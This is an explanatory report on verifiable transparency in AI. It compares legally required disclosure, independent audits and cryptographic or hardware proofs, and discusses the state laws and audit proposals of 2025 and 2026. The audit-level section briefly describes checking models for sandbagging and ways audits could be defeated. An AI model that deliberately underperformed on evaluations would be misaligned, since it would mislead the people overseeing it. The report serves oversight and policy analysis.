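# Verifiable transparency in AI systems: disclosure, audits and built-in proof

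## Disclosed, audited and built-in transparency

Transparency in artificial intelligence (AI) is verifiable when outsiders can test a developer's claims against the running system. A major model usually comes with a system card, a report in which the developer describes the model's tests, limits and safeguards. Regulators, business customers and researchers use these reports as evidence of how the model behaves. However, most of them use the model over the internet, on machines that the developer or a hosting company controls. The text they receive carries no proof of which model wrote it, so they cannot readily tell whether the system card describes the system they are using.

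How much a reader can know about an AI system depends on how claims about it are backed. Under *disclosure*, the developer publishes information, by choice or because a law requires it, and readers take it on trust. In an *audit*, an outside party checks the developer's claims, using access the developer grants. A *structural guarantee* is a property of the system's design that makes a false claim about the system fail a check or leave evidence, without anyone relying on the developer's word.

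### One claim under each arrangement

The claim "the model answering you is the one the safety report describes" has to refer to a snapshot, meaning one fixed version, because a developer can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. Checking only the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) is not enough to verify the claim, because answers also depend on hidden instructions, filters that block certain requests, and rules that route some questions to other models. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) counts an undisclosed change to any of these as a silent update if it materially affects what users see, even when the weights stay the same.

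Disclosure gives the reader the developer's statement and often a version name returned with each answer. The developer's own software fills in that name, so it adds less assurance than it seems to. Abraham and Bucknall looked at nine AI companies and found none that lets outsiders confirm that an answer came from the tested version. The reader has to trust the developer to be both honest and well organised, since a mix-up in deployment produces the same wrong label as a lie. The reader does not verify the claim at any point. If it is false, probably nothing happens until an employee speaks up or a researcher notices that the answers have changed. A law can penalise false statements, which gives developers a reason not to lie but does not by itself make a lie easier to detect.

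An audit adds a second statement, from someone who has examined the system, and its value depends on how thorough the examination was. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four levels of audit for the most capable systems. At the lowest level, which typically takes a few weeks, auditors largely accept what the company tells them. At the next, they confirm that the model they examine is the one the company has deployed, for instance by comparing statistical signatures, but they still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. Readers of an audit therefore have to trust the auditor's competence and independence, and at these two levels they must also trust the developer for much of the rest.

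An audit's conclusions can also become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes, because most of the checks happen during the audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want continuous monitoring as well. A good team should catch a claim that is false during the audit and can say so in its report, but the report won't cover a later change to the system that makes the claim false.

With a structural guarantee, the reader's own device can run the check at every use. Before the device sends a question, the server must present evidence from its hardware of exactly which software and model it has loaded. The device compares this evidence with a public entry for the version in the safety report and sends nothing if the two differ. A working service of this general kind exists for privacy claims, under a requirement that Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* calls "verifiable transparency".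 The reader trusts the chip's maker, the cryptography and the program that does the comparing. If the claim is false, the check fails immediately or the mismatch leaves a record that others can find.

A match shows that the server is running the version named in the report, but not that the developer ran the tests on that version or reported them fairly. Readers must take someone's word for that unless an auditor watched the tests or the developer built proof into them. Disclosure, audits and built-in proof therefore work better together. The highest audit level in the 2026 proposal combines auditing with built-in proof by relying on evidence from hardware, though the proposal considered that level infeasible at the time.

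Transparency in this sense covers what a system is and what happened in it. Explainability, as defined in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the AI risk guidance from the US standards institute NIST, covers how the system reached a decision. A reader could know for certain which model answered without knowing how it reached its answer. Busuioc's *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* follows earlier scholars in defining accountability as a relationship in which an actor must justify its conduct to a forum that can question it and pass judgement, and may face consequences.

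### Hashes, signatures and commitments

The built-in checks rest on a few tools from cryptography, most of them decades old.

A hash function turns any file into a short fingerprint of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a fingerprint of 64 characters, which begins 2cf24dba for the word "hello" and 185f8db3 for "Hello". Changing one letter scrambles the whole result, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint. Even if a model's weights fill hundreds of gigabytes, their hash is still 64 characters long, short enough to print in a system card.

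If a developer publishes the hash, an auditor who holds the weights can recompute it and compare. The hosting company Replicate already identifies each version of the models it serves by a hash, and Abraham and Bucknall conclude that an evaluator who notes the hash can later verify that the served version is bit-for-bit identical to the tested one. That conclusion seems slightly too strong, because a customer who never holds the file must still trust the host that the hash the server returns matches the model it is running. The hash identifies a file, but other evidence is needed to show that the server is running that file.

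A digital signature ties a statement to whoever made it. The developer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. It uses the private key to sign a statement such as "the model we tested has this hash", and anyone can use the public key to confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly those words. If even one character changes, the check fails. A false statement passes the check as well as a true one, but the developer cannot easily disown it later. Signatures can also show that a trusted party has approved a program. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) describes a certifier who signs the hash of a program it has verified, so that users can confirm that their own copy is the verified one.

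A commitment fixes a piece of information now so that its owner can reveal it later. Say a developer's safety team decides, before testing, to hold back any model that scores above 20 out of 100 on a test of hacking skill. The team wants to keep the limit secret for now, so that nobody tunes the model to land just under it. Outsiders want to be sure that the limit will not move once the results are in. Publishing the plain hash of "20" would give the secret away, since anyone could hash every number from 0 to 100 and see which one fits. So the team picks a long random number r and publishes

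C = H(r, 20),

where H is the hash function. Nobody can guess r, so C reveals nothing useful about the limit. After the test the team publishes r and 20, and anyone can recompute C. To pretend that the limit had been 35 all along, the team would need some other number r′ for which H(r′, 35) also equals C, and finding one is beyond any computer in practice.

Kroll and colleagues compare a commitment to a document in a sealed envelope, and call the extra value that opens it the opening key. They note that the owner can refuse to open the envelope, or can have sealed nonsense in it. Observers then know that something is wrong but not what, and the remedy has to come from an authority that can punish the refusal and assume the worst about the contents.

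Three further tools build on these. In remote attestation, a chip measures the software it has loaded and signs the result with a key locked inside the hardware, so a distant user can check what the machine is running. A transparency log is a public record. A company can add entries to it but cannot remove or alter them without being detected. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data.

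### Guaranteed under assumptions

A guarantee always depends on stated assumptions, even when it rests on mathematical proof. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) describes formal verification as seeking certainty "subject to certain assumptions". In the running example, the assumptions are roughly that nobody can forge the hash, that the signing key has never left the chip, that the chip reports what it really loaded, and that the program on the reader's device does the comparison correctly. Any of these can fail. Even for its most demanding level, the 2026 audit proposal lists undiscovered flaws in well-studied cryptography among the things auditors could miss.

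A different kind of limit is that a perfectly attested model can still be a bad one. As Kroll and colleagues explain, verification typically shows that software matches its specification but leaves open whether the specification is detailed enough, lawful or good policy.

Built-in proof has an advantage over disclosure because its assumptions are more specific. Disclosure requires trust in many things about a company, including its honesty and its record-keeping, and outsiders have few ways to examine them. Built-in proof can rest on a narrower claim, such as that a key has never left the chip, which security researchers can attack and publish their findings about.

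### Where the idea came from

*Accountable Algorithms*, a law review article by Kroll and other computer scientists and lawyers, argues that publishing the source code behind automated decisions, such as tax audits, credit offers and visas, is often unnecessary and often not enough. Legal scholars had argued for some twenty years that such decisions needed more transparency, and publishing the code was the obvious way to provide it. However much a government discloses about its rule for choosing whom to audit, a person it selects can still wonder whether officials followed the rule or singled them out on a whim.

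Two of their examples show the limits of publication. In many US jurisdictions, voting software must be certified before polling places can use it, but in many cases uncertified updates replaced the certified version under pressure to add functions or fix bugs. This is an earlier form of this report's running example. The other example is the US diversity visa lottery, which awards 50,000 permanent resident visas a year. Its program took random numbers from the computer's operating system, so running it again would not produce the same winners, even with the full code. Publishing the list of applicants would have exposed people who did not want others to know they had applied. The 2012 lottery first reported wrong results because of programming mistakes and lax management.

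They proposed instead to design systems that produce the evidence from the start. The agency publishes separate commitments to its decision rule, the data in a particular case, and the outcome, along with a zero-knowledge proof that applying the committed rule to the committed data gives the committed outcome. The public can check the proof without seeing the rule or anyone's data, and a court can later order the agency to reveal what it committed to. If the decision involves chance, the program derives every random draw from one recorded starting number, which the agency must not be able to choose alone. Their goal was procedural regularity, meaning that the agency announced its rules beforehand and applied them consistently in every case. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, from the same year, proposed a similar use of commitments and zero-knowledge proofs for public audits of secret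 records.

 The scheme in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (2017) keeps both the records and the rules private and rules out back-dating.

Within the year, Kim (2017) objected in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that bias often originates in broader social processes rather than in the code, so technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes. Kroll and colleagues had already conceded that procedural regularity does not make a rule a good one, and the disagreement is mostly about how much that concession weakens their case.

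The 2020 report applied the idea to AI developers as organisations rather than to single decisions. It grew out of a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019, which Kroll attended. During the writing, its subject narrowed from trust in AI development to what Brundage and colleagues call verifiable claims, which are falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess using evidence and arguments. This standard is deliberately looser than proof, because few claims about AI development allow anything like certainty. Many claims don't meet even this standard. For example, the report cites developers' promises to act in line with society's interests, which are hard to test until somebody makes them more precise.

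The report grouped its methods into three categories: institutional, such as outside audits and rewards for finding flaws; software, such as records of how a system was developed and used; and hardware, including remote attestation. Under hardware, it raised the concern in the running example, that a cloud service might save money by using a weaker model than it advertises. The practical obstacle at the time was that general-purpose processors had protected areas, but AI work was moving to specialised chips that lacked them.

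### Five proposals

Supporters of mandatory disclosure want laws that require developers to publish specified information about their models and tests, and that penalise false statements. Supporters of auditing want independent experts to examine, under confidentiality, the material that companies cannot or will not publish. Advocates of full release want developers to publish the weights, training data and code so that anyone can run and study the model. Others want AI services to run inside trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor meant to keep out even the machine's operator, and to prove to each user which software is loaded. The most demanding proposal is for mathematical proofs that a particular answer or model came from the computation the developer describes. Critics of all five approaches argue that knowing exactly which model is running leaves the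 main safety questions unanswered.

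## The case for published disclosure required by law

A law that makes developers publish information doesn't require new chips, new cryptography or a profession of AI auditors. The largest developers already write system cards, and several publish safety frameworks, which set out how the company tests for severe dangers and what it will do if it finds them. A legislature mainly has to require publication and penalize false statements. John Bailey argues in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandated transparency is the right place to start with a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

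Publication also reaches people whom nobody thought to consult. An auditor examines what its terms of reference cover and may report only to the company and a regulator. Anyone can compare a published document with what they know, including a hospital choosing a supplier, a novelist who suspects a model was trained on her books, and a rival's engineer who finds a test score implausible.

Another argument for disclosure is that other forms of oversight depend on information. Accountability in Busuioc's sense requires it, because a court or a parliament can't question conduct it doesn't know about. Disclosure lets them question that conduct, though it doesn't guarantee that they will.

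Published disclosures can also help lawmakers. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe a dilemma in which governments risk entrenching bad rules if they regulate AI early and risk serious harm if they wait. They present California's main AI safety law, SB 53, as a partial way out because it requires companies to produce evidence that can inform later laws. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert report that preceded the law, first outlined this approach and described it with the saying "trust but verify", though so far the laws rely more on trust in companies than on verification.

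### What developers must publish

The European Union's AI Act covers the most developers but requires little public disclosure. Since August 2025, anyone who brings a new general-purpose model to the EU market has had to keep technical documentation ready for regulators, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Only the summary has to be public. Developers of models released earlier have until August 2027 to comply. Stricter duties, including risk assessment and incident reporting, apply to models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the threshold given in Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*.

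In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how developers can comply. Developers who sign its safety chapter send their safety frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office, but they have to publish summaries only as far as needed to assess or reduce the risks, so regulators may learn a good deal about a model that its users never see. The Act's timetable gave the Commission power to fine these developers from August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

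California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires more public disclosure. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The statute, archived in AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased weights and the risks of using models inside the company.

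Developers must also publish a transparency report for each new model no later than its release. Some of the required contents are trivial, such as the release date, the supported languages and the developer's web address. Large developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon. A system card that contains the required information satisfies the reporting requirement.

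Other information goes only to the state. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Large developers also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law exempts these reports and summaries from public records requests. From January 2027, the office will publish an anonymised, aggregated digest of incidents each year.

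SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. Damage to a company's reputation probably matters more than the penalty.

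The law does little to verify that the model answering a user is the one in the safety report. A developer must publish a new report when it deploys a "substantially modified" version of a model, but the developer's own framework describes how it decides which modifications count. A developer could apparently rewrite a model's hidden instructions, or send some questions to a cheaper model, without publishing anything, as long as its criteria treated the change as minor. Many of the silent updates that Abraham and Bucknall describe may therefore be lawful. The law also does not require developers to publish a hash of the tested model, although doing so would cost almost nothing.

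Outsiders may not be able to tell which models SB 53 covers, since they rarely know how much computation went into training. The legislature seems to have recognized this problem, because it told the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and to aim for ones that people other than the developer can verify.

An older California law, AB 2013, covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 and made available to Californians, according to CalMatters' digest of state legislation. Since January 2026, it has required developers to post a high-level summary of the datasets used to train these systems. The summary must include where the data came from, how much there was, whether it contained personal information or copyrighted work, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and whether some of it was synthetic (machine-generated).

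New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version passed in 2025 differed markedly from California's SB 53, but an amendment signed in March 2026 brought it close to that law, according to *The new frontier* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. New York kept at least one additional requirement. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information changes materially. Illinois has since enacted its own frontier AI law, SB 315.

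Congress could override much of this. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would suspend state AI laws for three years, though Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that nobody has formally introduced it. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators have a draft that would override state laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

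### What companies publish when they can choose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have run since 2023, is the best measure of how much developers disclose. (A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks.) *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power, and the rest concern the model itself and what happens after release. Each indicator has a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of an adequate disclosure.

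The team asked 23 companies to submit reports on their practices. Of the 13 companies it scored, seven did so. For the other six, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, the team gathered public information itself with help from AI agents, and checked the agents' findings by hand. It scored every company against the indicators and gave companies a chance to clarify their practices.

The companies' average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and disclosed six items that no other company did. xAI and the image generator Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models and the effects of that use. They disclosed more about their tests of abilities and risks, but often not enough for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with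 the test questions, so readers can't tell how much of a model's test score reflects memorisation.

The average had been 58 in 2024, but the two figures are not directly comparable, so the fall does not by itself show that companies became less open. For 2025 the team rewrote the indicators and made the list more demanding, for instance by asking for the five largest sources under each method of acquiring data. It also added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, which all scored below the new average or close to it. The 2024 average was high in large part because every company assessed that year submitted a report, and companies used those reports to publish information for the first time. Mistral, whose score fell by 37 points, was among those that did not submit one in 2025.

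Some of the decline is real, though. Wan and colleagues found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they once published. AI21 Labs, one of the better performers, disclosed its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but withheld them in 2025. Meta's score fell 29 points and OpenAI's fell 14, but it is hard to tell from the totals how much of those losses came from the new indicators.

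The distribution of scores may matter more to the case for legislation than the trend. Five of the most important developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) ranked in the exact middle of the table. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid ranking near the bottom but gain little from being much more open than their rivals. They also do not expect market forces to improve transparency on many of the most opaque subjects. If they are right, voluntary requests can increase disclosure only so far, and going further will require a legal duty.

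However, the laws passed so far are not well matched to the gaps in what companies disclose. SB 53 requires risk assessments, which companies already published a fair amount about, but not disclosure of training computation, energy use or data on how people use the models. AB 2013 covers training data, at a high level. This mismatch reflects which bills could pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that the more ambitious state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Such laws mostly prevent companies from stopping publication when it becomes inconvenient.

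The index gives companies points for disclosing information, but the scoring does not establish whether the information is true. IBM's score of 95 shows only that it disclosed more than any other company in the index. This limit affects the whole case for disclosure.

### The retreat from safety pledges

Companies can also publish a promise and later withdraw it. In July 2026 several outlets, including WBUR in *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), reported that leading developers had done this. The study in WBUR's headline is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which is separate from the transparency index. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using public documents, press reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic ranked first with a C+.

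The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their systems approached specified danger levels. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

The grades should be read with some caution. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their weights. The finding about pledges depends less on the panel's opinions, since anyone can compare the old and new versions of a framework. That comparison is possible only because the companies published both, which supports the case for disclosure.

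But publication did not hold the companies to their word, and it's not clear that SB 53 would have. The law requires a large developer to follow its framework, but the developer writes the framework and may weaken it at any time, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer that may have to pay for breaking a promise also has a reason to make vaguer promises. The Future of Life Institute already complains that some frameworks lack numerical thresholds. It also concedes that it could not verify individual company claims and had to assume official reports were truthful, which it calls "a significant limitation given the high stakes involved."

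### Three disclosure fallacies

In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer the most systematic criticism of disclosure laws. They support transparency but argue that current policy on training data rests on three mistaken assumptions. They compare the laws to nutrition labels on food, an analogy that advocates of disclosure often use too.

The information a law requires companies to disclose may not serve the law's stated purpose. Shen and colleagues call this shortfall a specification gap. They distinguish descriptions of a dataset from access to it, and divide access into membership queries (is this document in the data?), partial samples and the full dataset. AB 2013 requires only descriptions. Suppose the novelist wants to know whether a company trained its model on her books. The company must state whether its datasets include copyrighted material,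 but for a model trained on much of the web the answer is almost certain to be yes, whether or not her books were used. A membership query would answer her question, but the law gives her no right to one.

Defenders of disclosure can accept this criticism more easily than the others, because legislators can act on it when they write the next law. A law meant to protect authors could require developers to offer such a search. That is harder than it sounds, since texts overlap and a model may have learned a passage from a review that quoted it, but these are practical problems that don't undermine the case for disclosure.

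The enforcement gap arises when a law requires companies to disclose information but there is no way to ensure that they do so accurately. Someone who has only the finished model can check very little. Models can memorise a text without reproducing it, so a failure to extract a passage does not show that it was absent from the training data. Questioning the model cannot reveal whether people consented to the use of their data or how much the workers who labelled it were paid.

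Shen and colleagues distinguish between checking whether a developer used the data it disclosed and checking whether it disclosed everything. Statistical methods for the first compare the probability the model assigns to the disclosed texts with the probability it assigns to similar texts from outside the training set. The second is much harder, because the checker has to guess what is missing before testing for it. The methods are therefore weakest when a developer leaves out data it wants to hide, which is when they would be most useful.

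*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, an advocacy group for AI regulation, makes the same criticism of California's safety law. It argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

Defenders can answer that much of the law works this way. Tax authorities don't audit every return, but the risk of exposure keeps many people honest. SB 53 raises that risk by protecting staff who report violations to the attorney general and by requiring large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. Ziosi and colleagues argue that California will need a stronger system for assessing companies' claims and treat SB 53 as a first step towards one.

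The reply holds where employees know that a statement is false and are willing to say so. But SB 53's special protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who prepared the training data and knows that the AB 2013 summary is wrong would usually have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. And no employee can report a mistake that nobody inside the company has noticed, such as a mix-up over which version is running. Of the three gaps, this one most weakens disclosure as a form of *verifiable* transparency, because better drafting cannot close it and someone has to be able to check whether the disclosures are true.

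The third mistaken assumption is that disclosure changes what companies do. Shen and colleagues call this problem an impact gap and draw on extensive research on mandatory disclosure in other fields. One study of 18 disclosure policies found that publication was often ineffective or even counterproductive. Another concluded that most people find the large volume of mandated information neither understandable nor useful. For example, a user who learns that a chatbot's training data included personal information usually cannot find out whether her own data was in it, and can do little about it except stop using the chatbot.

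Defenders of disclosure laws can fairly point out that AI disclosures have specialist readers who can act on behalf of everyone else. Few shoppers study an ingredients list, but journalists and consumer groups do, and manufacturers have to consider them. Outside scrutiny also seems able to make developers publish more. In 2024, companies responded to the transparency index by publishing new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, and some set up internal processes to do so. This doesn't show that they behaved more safely, though, and there is little sign so far that scrutiny can make developers accept a costly restriction. Four leading companies weakened their pledges to pause while researchers and reporters were watching.

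### The trade-secret objection

Developers also object that disclosure gives away what they have spent heavily to learn. xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued California's attorney general in federal court at the end of December 2025, days before AB 2013 took effect. It argued that information about its datasets is a trade secret and that forcing the company to publish it takes property without compensation. It also argued that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling speech and is too vague to follow.

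Developers have some reason to worry that disclosing their training data would help competitors. They train similar kinds of models on similar chips, so much of the difference between models may come from how developers choose and prepare data. A rival who learned which sources a company favours, and in what proportions, could save months of experiments.

In March 2026 the judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law while the case went on. He accepted that details of datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but found that xAI had described its secrets too abstractly. For instance, it had not shown that it used unusual datasets or cleaned them in an unusual way. The ruling was preliminary, and a company with a more specific claim could still succeed. Such a claim is awkward to make, because the company has to explain what is special about its data to keep that information secret.

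IBM's score suggests that a company can disclose extensively without being ruined. But it is weak evidence about xAI, because IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may reward openness more than consumers do. The three highest scorers on the index all focus on business customers.

SB 53 lets developers redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This makes the law easier to defend in court, but the public has to take the developer's word that each redaction was necessary.

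AB 2013 has no comparable exception. It needs one less as long as its summaries stay general, but general summaries leave the novelist without an answer. Requiring more detail to close the specification gap would strengthen the trade-secret objection. Shen and colleagues see one other option, which is to develop techniques that let outsiders verify a claim about the data while the developer reveals less of it.

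## The case for independent auditors with confidential access

Financial auditing has long provided a way to check a company's claims without publishing its secrets. An outside accountant examines the company's books, keeps the contents confidential, and publishes a signed opinion on whether the accounts are fair. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for developers of the most capable AI systems. Auditors would use confidential information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards.

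Advocates of independent audits argue that publication alone cannot earn trust, because many of the details that matter are rightly confidential. Publishing exactly how a developer tests whether a model can help build a biological weapon might give readers some of that help, and a full account of how the developer protects the model's weights would help someone steal them. Much of the rest is hard for non-specialists to interpret. A hospital manager can read that a model stayed below a danger threshold but can't judge whether the testers tried hard enough to bring out the dangerous ability. The developer's own specialists can judge this, but they work for a company that wants to release the model.

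Confidential information will probably matter more over time. Companies may use some dangerous systems only internally, so people who test public products won't encounter them. Companies may also publish less as criminals and hostile states learn to misuse published information.

An auditor with access to the whole company can also examine more than the model described in a system card. Developers run many versions at once, including internal ones with fewer safeguards. An auditor who examined only the public chatbot could correctly find it well protected and still mislead readers about the company. If the weights are stored on a poorly guarded server, a thief could steal them and run the model without the chatbot's safeguards. At least two frontier developers have already had AI research secrets stolen.

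Some evidence suggests that outside testing helps. Government institutes in the UK and the US have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. These developers took part voluntarily, though, so the tests don't show how an audit would go at a company that resented it. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do most of the auditing because governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts. Governments would set the rules and punish negligent audits. As of December 2025, most outside evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user, and some system cards did not name them.

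### Four levels of assurance

The proposal has four levels of audit, called AI Assurance Levels, and auditors would state in each report which level they applied. Its cost and readiness estimates date from January 2026. The cost estimates are very uncertain, and the readiness dates for levels 2 to 4 depended on new investment.

| Level | Typical duration | Rough cost | Estimated readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
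| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible |
| 2: moderate | Several months or more | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3: high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

A level 1 audit covers one system. The auditor mostly has black-box access, which means sending the model questions and reading its answers without seeing its internal workings. Unlike ordinary users, the auditor can also compare several versions of the model, read its written reasoning and switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. The company supplies an organisation chart, written statements about training and a few internal documents. The auditor runs private tests for dangerous abilities, makes a limited attempt to break the safeguards and interviews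 key staff.

An audit at this level can reveal a model that writes working attack code under standard tests, or an obvious conflict between a company's policies and its documents. It can't detect an ability that takes unusual skill to bring out, a gap between the documents and what staff really do, or anything the company chooses to hide. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Brundage and colleagues count the research group METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first audits at this level, though they acknowledge that some other professions would not call such work an audit.

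At level 2, the auditor examines the company as well as the system and relies mainly on direct evidence. The auditor can now see some of the model's internals, samples of training logs, parts of the training data and records of how the company allocated its computing power. The auditor also reads the full safety case, the company's structured argument that its system is safe. To check it, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and looks for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Release checklists and interviews across several departments help show whether managers followed the written policy. This audit should expose negligence and cherry-picked results. But the auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them, so they could miss a secret training run.

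Level 3 is a standing arrangement with several auditors who have full access to every model, can examine any process or decision, and can read internal messages about safety. Automated monitoring alerts them to changes, and they review major decisions, such as starting a large training run, as the company makes them. They should catch most concealment, but the audit still depends on the monitoring working and on at least one auditor being honest and competent. Collusion or tampered chips could defeat it. Someone other than the developer must pay for the audit.

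Level 4 is for cases where a well-funded company might try hard to cheat. Hardware provides evidence of what software it is running, and tamper-evident logs record what happens across the company's machines. Several separately chosen teams make unannounced inspections, and engineers take apart sample chips to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues borrow this standard from arms control and suggest that the United States and China might need it to verify an agreement on AI safety.

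They recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier developers, since it matches the best existing practice and companies can start at once. They recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art. This group could include, for example, any company that in the past year produced a system no more than three months behind the best at the time. The most capable systems can do the most damage, so greater confidence in their safeguards justifies a higher cost. They leave open when to require more, and warn that impossible demands encourage auditors to cut corners.

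Level 1 is a weak minimum, however. An auditor who largely takes the company's statements at face value adds expertise but little protection against dishonesty. Auditors also do not verify until level 2 that the deployed model matches the tested one.

### What auditors would need to rule out deception

An auditor can examine everything a company provides and still miss what it withholds. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem, and it is probably the hardest obstacle to the two upper levels. Some of the most serious acts leave little trace. For example, an employee could disable a safety feature with a small change, or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

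Under compute accounting, auditors would track how a company uses its computing power and compare the total with the training runs and services it has disclosed. If they could account for 97% of the total, any hidden training run would have to fit into the remaining 3%, which could rule out the secret training of a very large model. Copying a model's weights or omitting a filter takes almost no computing power, so this method would do little to detect either. The proposal therefore also includes rewards for whistleblowers.

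Auditors with deeper access, like arms control inspectors, often need the information that the other side most wants to protect. Companies could vet auditors thoroughly and divide the secrets among them. AI tools could summarise documents while leaving out sensitive details. Auditors could also run tests inside protected hardware, which Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried on small systems.

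The upper levels also require monitoring between inspections. One option is to place auditors inside the company with at least as much access as its employees, as US overseers do at nuclear plants and the largest financial institutions. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) lists embedded outside evaluators among current policy proposals for AI. Embedded auditors would see far more than visiting ones, but familiarity with the staff could make them less critical. A technical option is a data diode, a one-way connection that could send a small, agreed amount of information out of a data centre but not carry commands in. That information might show, for example, that the machines are still running an audited model and have not switched to training a new one.

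### The rules made in 2026

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the law goes significantly further than those in California and New York by requiring an independent audit every year. The audit requirement takes effect on January 1, 2028, for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

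The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the signed text, requires the developer to give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. These include unredacted versions of whatever the developer published, so someone outside the company can see what the redactions hide. The developer may require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the developer substantially complied with the law's main duties, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

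This is mainly a compliance audit. The bill does not explicitly require the auditor to test a model or confirm which version users are getting. As under California's SB 53, the developer writes the safety framework it has to follow. But the auditor can find out whether the company did what it promised, which outsiders can rarely do under SB 53. The work resembles the organisational half of a level 2 audit, without the technical half.

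California enacted two laws on September 9, 2026, that focus on the auditors themselves. The first, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to write criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider their technical staff, their independence and how they handle conflicts of interest, and write procedures for suspending them. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

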